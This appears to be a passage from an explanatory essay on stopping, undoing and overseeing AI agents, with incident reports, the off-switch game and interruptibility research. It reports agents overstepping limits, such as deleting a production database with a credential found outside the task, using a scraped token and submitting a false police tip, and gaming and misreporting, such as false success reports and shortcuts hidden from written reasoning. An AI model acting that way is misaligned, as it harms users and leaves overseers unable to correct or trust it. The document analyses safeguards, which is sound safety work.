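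In this case the window closed for each batch of messages as the agent moved them, and was still open for the rest when Yue reached the computer. She used little of the time budget noticing and deciding, but sending the command took as long as running to another room. If the agent had been running on a rented server, she would have had to find a way to log in while the deletions continued. A stop button on the phone that shut down the harness directly would have cut the delay in sending the command to a second or two.

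Yue could probably have recovered any emails the agent had moved by then, because the agent's command used the word "trash" and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for a month. The AI Incident Database records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Two months later, an agent deleted a company's data too quickly for anyone to stop it. The company, PocketOS, sells software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane says the agent deleted the production database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds, through a single request to Railway, which hosted them.

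The deletion most likely happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane posted his account on Saturday 25 April and wrote that it had happened "yesterday afternoon". gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) also puts it on a Friday afternoon. Some reports instead give 25 April, the date of Crane's post.

A post on bubbles.town explains how one request could do so much damage. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it found that its credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token (a kind of password for programs) that it found in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway also accepted it for deleting production volumes and asked for no confirmation. Railway kept each volume's backups inside the same volume, so the request deleted those too.

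Some of these details come from the agent's own explanation, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises treating them with skepticism. A model asked why it did something writes a plausible account, which may not match what produced the action. But people can check the token's permissions and where the backups were stored without asking the model, and those two facts explain most of the damage.

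Nine seconds would have left very little time to intervene, even for an overseer who was watching and could cancel the request. A better moment to act came earlier, when the agent started looking for a token outside its task. A program can watch for this, because an agent doing routine work in staging has little reason to open unrelated files that contain credentials.

*AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that PocketOS needed 30 hours to restore the business, 12,000 times as long as the deletion took, and expected a full reconstruction of the data to take weeks. It says that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion. According to The Verge, the data was eventually recovered.

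Crane could not undo the deletion himself, but his hosting company evidently could, at least in part. His post had 4.5 million views, and a customer with a smaller audience might have waited longer for the same help. Companies should find out before an accident what their hosting provider can recover and how quickly. Even recovering all the data would not have undone the hours the rental firms spent without a booking system.

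### A false tip to the police

Even a fast undo doesn't help until someone notices that something is wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which its Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police.

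The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page did not describe a suspect. It submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", the company said (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026).

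Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say the company told them nine days later, on 7 October, and they called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's report dates the notification to 8 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The two sides reportedly met that day, which may explain the difference.

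Once the model submitted the form, Anthropic could no longer prevent the tip and could only compensate by telling the police that it was false. This would have become less useful each day, because detectives who believed the tip could have spent weeks looking for a witness who did not exist. The tip did no such harm because the police website, without any involvement from Anthropic, had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

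In another case, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the required fee. Anthropic could pay the fee and delete its copy of the data, but the agency would have to trust that no other copies existed. In a third case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If the only safeguard was an instruction to stop there, the weakness was the same as in Lemkin's case.

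Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact", and that in most of them Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that, in its tests, blocked all of the described cases. This is weak evidence that the tools would block future cases, because Anthropic built them after seeing these ones.

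### A rollback that increased the damage

Undoing a change in a hurry can make matters worse. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of faulty trading. No AI agent was involved. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in a 2013 order that fined the firm $12 million.

Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent orders to stock exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code marked certain orders with a marker that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. The seven updated servers handled these orders properly. The eighth still had Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the check for whether it had bought or sold enough no longer worked.

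While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Marked orders were still arriving, so those seven began running Power Peg too. If the orders were spread evenly across the servers, the share that went wrong rose from one in eight to all of them. The 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades.

Knight could not simply cancel the trades, because each involved another party. It had built up about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It had to sell the first group and buy back the second, and it lost the $460 million in doing so.

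Knight had missed an earlier chance to fix the eighth server at almost no cost, before any faulty order went out. Its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, the first about 90 minutes ahead. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

During the crisis, Knight would have done better to stop sending orders before looking for the cause. The same sequence makes sense after an agent's mistake. If the agent is still running when people restore a database it deleted, it may delete the database again because its unfinished task still requires that. The overseer should stop the agent, cancel its credentials and save a copy of the damaged system before restoring anything. The copy lets people reverse the rollback if it was a mistake.

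### Safeguards that a falling bomb lacks

Software designers can add several barriers between a mistaken command and a permanent loss. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete old test data, but the agent confuses two names and issues a command to delete the live customer database.

If the agent is working on a test copy, the command deletes only the copy. Someone can notice that the customer records are missing, correct the mistake and run the task again. The test copy protects the live system only if nothing in the test environment can reach that system. At PocketOS, the agent was working in staging but found a token there that gave it access to production.

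If the agent has to work on the live system, the next safeguard is to limit its permissions. The company can give it a token that only lets it delete tables whose names begin with "test", so the database rejects a command to delete any other table, regardless of the model's output. This protection depends on somebody having checked what the token really allows. Crane's company had not realised that its web-address token could delete data.

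Even when an agent has permission to run a command, the system can hold the command for approval. The approval request should describe the effect as well as the command. A reviewer learns very little from "Delete volume 7f3a", but most people would stop if they read "permanently delete 48,000 customer records, last changed two minutes ago". A program has to look up these facts in the database, because if the agent is wrong about what the volume contains, its description will be wrong too.

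A program can also block some actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious to detect models trying to break out of a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The delay for harmless actions is presumably short. Such a classifier only catches the kinds of behaviour it was trained to recognise, and it may miss a mistaken deletion, which looks much like a correct one.

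If the reviewer approves the deletion by mistake, delayed execution gives people another chance to stop it. The system marks the database as deleted and cuts off access immediately, but erases the data only after seven days. Cutting off access first, which system administrators call a "scream test", makes the mistake obvious. Customers complain within minutes, and an engineer removes the mark. If the database stayed in use for the whole week, nobody would notice the mistake until the data was gone.

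If the data has already been erased, the company can restore it from a snapshot, a saved copy of the database at one moment. With hourly snapshots, the company loses at most an hour of changes, and half an hour on average. The snapshots must be stored where the agent's credentials don't give it access, unlike the backups at PocketOS.

Staff have to compensate for the remaining damage. They can rebuild the missing half-hour from payment records and confirmation emails, apologise to customers and refund those who lost a booking.

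Several imperfect barriers can give strong protection if they fail independently. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent attempts a disastrous deletion in one task in 1,000. Permissions block 95 per cent of these attempts, reviewers catch 80 per cent of the rest, and snapshots allow full recovery in 98 per cent of what remains. Permanent loss then occurs in one task in five million. But if one attempt in 100 uses a credential that bypasses all three barriers, those attempts alone cause permanent loss in one task in 100,000, 50 times as often. The PocketOS incident, as Crane describes it, looks like the second case, because a single token got the agent past every barrier.

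### Tests of undo for agents

Researchers have begun to build undo into AI agents and test it. Boyang Yan's *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that saves a snapshot of the agent's files before an action and restores it if the action fails. A separate filter blocks commands that match a list of dangerous types. In Yan's experiments, the filter blocked every high-risk command and the system restored the files after every failure. The system added about 1.8 seconds, or 14.5 per cent, to each action. An agent taking 200 actions would need about six more minutes, which most users would probably accept.

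The perfect scores call for some caution because Yan tested one small model on a purpose-built network, and a filter does best on the dangers its author anticipated. The snapshots also cover only files. They would have helped Gupta, a user described below, but could not have restored the PocketOS volume, which was on another company's servers.

Being able to undo actions may also make agents better at their work. In *STRATUS* (2025), Yinfang Chen and colleagues tested agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems. The agents check the system's health after an attempted repair. If the repair has made things worse, they undo its steps in reverse order and try something else, so a failed attempt does not complicate the next one. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as the best earlier agents. Some of this improvement may come from dividing the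 work among several specialised agents, which STRATUS also does. To make undo possible, the researchers restricted the agents to actions with a known way to reverse them. Agents that send emails or make payments cannot always work within that restriction.

### Costs and gaps

Storage is usually the smallest cost of keeping old copies of data. Most systems save only what has changed. If 2 per cent of a one-terabyte database changes each day, one full copy and 30 days of changes take up about 1.6 terabytes, compared with 30 terabytes for 30 full daily copies. Keeping old copies can also conflict with a duty to delete. A customer who asks a company to erase their data does not expect it to stay in a snapshot for months.

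Delaying an agent's action can hold up later steps, which often need the result of earlier ones. For example, an agent that has to replace a database table with a new one of the same name can't wait a week for the old table to be deleted. It can instead rename the old table, create the new one, and leave the renamed table to expire. Similar workarounds exist for many database actions, but not for an urgent payment or an emergency message, which would be useless after a long enough delay.

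Approving requests requires attention, and users already approve well over nine in ten. Spending a minute on each step of a 250-step task would take more than four hours. Asking only about irreversible steps would reduce this to two minutes if they occurred at the rate Anthropic estimated for its agents' actions, but a person or a program would have to recognise those steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form that looked like any other despite the rule against destructive submissions.

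Restoring a system to an earlier state also removes good changes made since then. If an agent corrupts 40 customer records on Monday and nobody notices until Friday, restoring Monday's snapshot from just before the error repairs those 40 but wipes out four days of everyone else's work. The company would do better to copy only the 40 records from the snapshot, if it knows which ones the agent changed. It can identify them from a log of every action the agent took, kept where the agent cannot edit it.

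Operations that stop halfway are harder to repair. Databases avoid the problem with *transactions*, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. No transaction covers a database, a bank and an email service at once, so an agent that fails after taking payment but before recording the order can leave a customer charged for an order that doesn't exist. If it then retries the whole task, it may charge the customer again. Payment companies guard against this by letting the sender attach a unique number to each request, so their systems can recognise and ignore repeats.

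An agent can also wrongly believe that an action has taken effect. Vanlightly, who writes about what to do after AI goes wrong, mentions Anurag Gupta, who lost files in July 2025 while trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. By Gupta's account, the agent tried to create a folder and failed, but continued as though it had succeeded. It then tried to move his files into the missing folder one by one. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file to the folder's name, so each file overwrote the one before it. Every step looked like ordinary tidying, so an overseer approving them one at a time would have had little reason to object. If the harness had checked that the folder existed before the first move, the files would have been saved.

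## How a trained system can react to being stopped

The Fritz-X's spoilers responded in the same way each time the bombardier moved his stick. How far the bomb then moved depended on its speed and the air, but not on its target or how often he had already corrected it. By contrast, a trained AI system that plans towards a goal may allow for the chance that somebody will stop it. If a system learns from experience that includes interruptions, these can also change its later behaviour, even if nobody intended them to.

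Neither effect requires a fear of death. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so a plan that keeps people away from the switch is more likely to succeed.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem with a simple game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action. It can act at once without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure whether the action is good for her. If the robot is off, the outcome has a value of zero for her.

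Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the robot waits and the human never errs, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on average. The robot therefore does better by waiting and leaving the off switch alone.

If the human makes the wrong choice 30 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.7. Acting at once is worth 7, so the robot does better by bypassing her. The two options are equal when her error rate is about 18 per cent. The table shows that the kind of error matters too, while the value of acting at once stays at 7 in every row.

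| What the human does | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 9 | Wait |
| Allows every good action, misses half the bad ones | 8 | Wait |
| Allows everything | 7 | No difference |
| Stops every bad action and 30% of the good ones | 6.3 | Act |
| Errs 30% of the time either way | 5.7 | Act |

If a reviewer's only mistake is to miss dangers, waiting for review is never worse than acting, because at worst the robot does what it would have done anyway. Waiting can be worse only if the reviewer wrongly stops good actions. An overly cautious reviewer may therefore give the robot a reason to avoid review, while one who approves everything gives it no such reason but also provides no protection.

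The result depends on the robot's uncertainty. If the robot puts the chance of a good action at 99 per cent instead of 90, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting for a human who never errs is worth 9.9. Acting becomes the better choice if the human errs 2 per cent of the time. A robot that is certain gains nothing from waiting for the human, and does worse by waiting if the human might wrongly stop it.

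Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational human to decide is never worse for a robot than acting or switching itself off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot learns something about the action's value from the human's choice. If she pressed the switch at random, her choice would carry no information, and the robot would do at least as well with one of the alternatives.

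For a human who errs, they derive a formula that assumes the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*:

advantage of waiting = *σ*² × responsiveness − |*μ*| × chance of being overruled

Responsiveness is how much more likely the human is, on average, to allow the action for each extra unit of value. The second term is what the robot would lose by waiting if the human overruled it at random. With a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 9, as in the example above, the advantage of waiting for a perfect human is about 1.1. Halving the standard deviation cuts this to about 0.1, so even a moderate gain in confidence can remove most of the incentive to wait.

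A robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler a big red stop button would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving. However, a robot that underestimates its adult overseer would use the same reasoning to ignore the switch.

### What can go wrong with the argument

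The most serious objection is that the argument for deferring fails when the robot is confident but wrong, which is when people most need an off switch. Suppose the action is harmful one time in ten, but the robot puts the chance at one in a hundred, and the human errs one time in ten. By the robot's estimate, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting about 8.9, so it acts. By the true figures, acting is worth 7 and waiting 7.9, so waiting is better.

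Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the real uncertainty, and that adding more reduces its usefulness more when it has many actions to choose from. A robot that asked about everything would also need more attention than people can give. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, with a human of limited rationality, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its off switch working but doesn't guarantee that it will.

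The game also assumes that an action loses no value while the agent waits. If a reviewer takes an hour and the delay lowers the value of a good action from 10 to 7, waiting is worth 6.3 even with a perfect reviewer, which is less than acting at once. A slow overseer can therefore give an agent the same incentive to act without waiting as an unreliable one. Designers can remove much of this incentive by giving agents work that loses little value when delayed.

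The human is also the robot's only source of information in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites related work by Garber and colleagues showing that even a robot with the right goal can resist shutdown if it knows something the human doesn't. For example, an agent might have concluded from a log that a deletion is safe, while the overseer sees only an alarming request and would refuse it. Bypassing the overseer would produce a better result if the agent has read the log correctly, but it would also remove the last check against a misreading.

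All of this assumes the robot's goal is to benefit the human. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers a capable agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. For such an agent, a possible human veto is only a risk to the goal. Clark argues that even a goal of promoting human welfare, which would rule out destroying humanity, might still allow the agent to make people less likely to use their veto. People could keep the off switch but never find a reason to press it. Clark presents this as an incentive, not a prediction, and accepts that researchers dispute how many real systems have settled goals in this sense.

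Other researchers have tried to make systems accept shutdown without relying on uncertainty alone. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to modify a goal so that an agent pursuing it shuts down on request and neither prevents nor causes the request. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that a small set of separate utilities can guarantee such behaviour in a version of the off-switch game where the two players see different things. Both results concern idealised agents, and neither automatically applies to a language model that learned its behaviour from text and rewards, because developers don't currently build such models by writing down a utility function.

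### How interruptions can distort learning

A system can also come to avoid interruption without reasoning about it. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that earn more. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts down the robot outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, working outside earns 0.5 on average. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, even though the human only wanted to keep it dry and still needs the boxes from outside.

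The same process could teach a robot to disable its stop button, or to press it. If shutdown gives zero reward, a robot that expects positive rewards earns more by staying on, while one that expects negative rewards earns more by being switched off. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains that a *safely interruptible* agent should neither disable the button nor press it.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution has two parts. The first is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its environment. When the human presses the button, a separate set of rules takes control of the robot, for example making it stop or back away from a cliff.

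The second part concerns how the robot learns from those forced actions. One common method, Q-learning, values a step by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next. Another, Sarsa, uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next. Suppose the robot goes outside and the human shuts it down because of rain. Sarsa uses the value of the forced shutdown, which is 0, so over many trips the value of going outside falls to 0.5 and the robot stays indoors. Q-learning uses the value of carrying a box, which is 1, because that was still the best action available. A small change to Sarsa avoids the problem by using the action the robot would normally have chosen instead of the forced one.

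The proof requires the robot to ignore some button presses early in its training, because if the human always interrupted it in certain situations, it might never learn what to do in them. Under one permitted schedule, with its constant at the highest value allowed, the robot ignores one press in ten after 100 visits to a situation and one in 100 after 10,000. With a smaller constant, the robot ignores fewer presses but also explores less. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) identifies this dependence on a slow enough schedule as a weakness. It suggests moving the interrupted robot into a simulation where it seems to keep earning rewards, which would work only while the robot couldn't tell the difference.

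It is also doubtful how far the result applies to today's AI agents. Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model directly to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether these methods could easily be made safe to interrupt. *AI Safety Gridworlds* groups them with Sarsa as unsafe by default but sometimes fixable.

Discarding interrupted runs is an unreliable fix because it can also distort what the agent learns. Suppose an agent takes a harmful shortcut in 100 training runs, each of which would earn a reward of 1, and the overseer stops 80 of them. If stopped runs count as zero, the shortcut earns 0.2 on average, but the agent may also learn to avoid situations where people watch closely. If the developers discard the stopped runs, the remaining 20 all earn 1, and the shortcut appears to succeed every time.

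A safely interruptible agent learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to prepare for being stopped. An agent moving records between databases would not save its progress just because a shutdown was due at 2 a.m. Orseau and Armstrong note that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution, because people would want the agent to put its work in order first.

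### The tail flare and written reasoning

To stop a system, an operator first has to see what it is doing. The Fritz-X's flare showed the bombardier where the bomb was, however he steered. If the flare went out or smoke hid it, he would know that he had lost sight of the bomb. His corrections could not change the flare so that it showed the bomb on course when it was drifting.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. If a model writes that it plans to cheat on a test, a person or program reading the text can step in before it does. But training shapes the reasoning as well as the actions. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, it can avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it.

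Google found this effect when a training penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also reports that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent over the same training run. Anyone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse.

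The number of shortcuts the model mentioned probably fell by much less than the 61 per cent drop in shortcut-related words. If the other two figures count the same shortcuts, there were 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 80 of them, down from 89, and took about 46 silently, up from 11. It therefore probably wrote less about each shortcut as well as leaving more of them out. Reading the reasoning would still have revealed nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts at the end of training.

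The run was small and was not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But Google also did a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that penalising the reasoning caused the change. It doesn't show that the model meant to deceive anyone, since training that favours reasoning without certain words can remove those words without the model planning to hide anything.

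Developers can avoid this problem by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, which is Google's policy. They also need to test how far the reasoning can be trusted. Cheng notes that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, but that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist.

The harness's log is the closest thing an AI agent has to the Fritz-X's tail flare, since it records each command whether or not the model mentions it. The log doesn't record why the agent acted, so the model's reasoning is still useful for catching a bad plan before the first harmful command. If the reasoning conflicts with the log, the overseer should trust the log.

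### Ending the process

In some tests, models did not comply with human oversight. A sceptic can reply that this matters less than it seems to, because present systems usually stop when somebody ends the process that runs them, which does not require the model's cooperation. On this view, people should worry more about what an agent is permitted to do and how fast it acts than about how it responds to being stopped.

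Recent accidents with AI agents mostly support the sceptic. Summer Yue's agent stopped deleting her emails once she ended its processes, and her main difficulty was getting to the computer. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds and depended on a token with far too many permissions. In both cases, an agent that did not resist being stopped would have done the same damage if it had received the order just as late. Tighter permissions and a faster stop button would help whether or not the off-switch game describes real systems, and a company with a limited budget should probably start there.

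The argument is strongest for aborts. An overseer can abort an AI agent's task by shutting down the harness, regardless of what the model has learned. Correcting the task, for instance by telling the agent to keep the invoices and delete only the advertisements, usually depends on how the model has learned to respond. The Fritz-X bombardier used the same tail controls to abort and to correct. If an agent responds badly to corrections, its overseer may have to stop it altogether and lose the useful part of its work.

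Somebody also has to decide to end the process, often using information from the agent. Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but it did. Such an error is dangerous even if the agent wasn't protecting itself, because a false report that all is well can delay an abort as effectively as resistance can. An overseer should therefore base the decision to stop at least partly on evidence the model didn't write, such as the command log or a direct look at the files.
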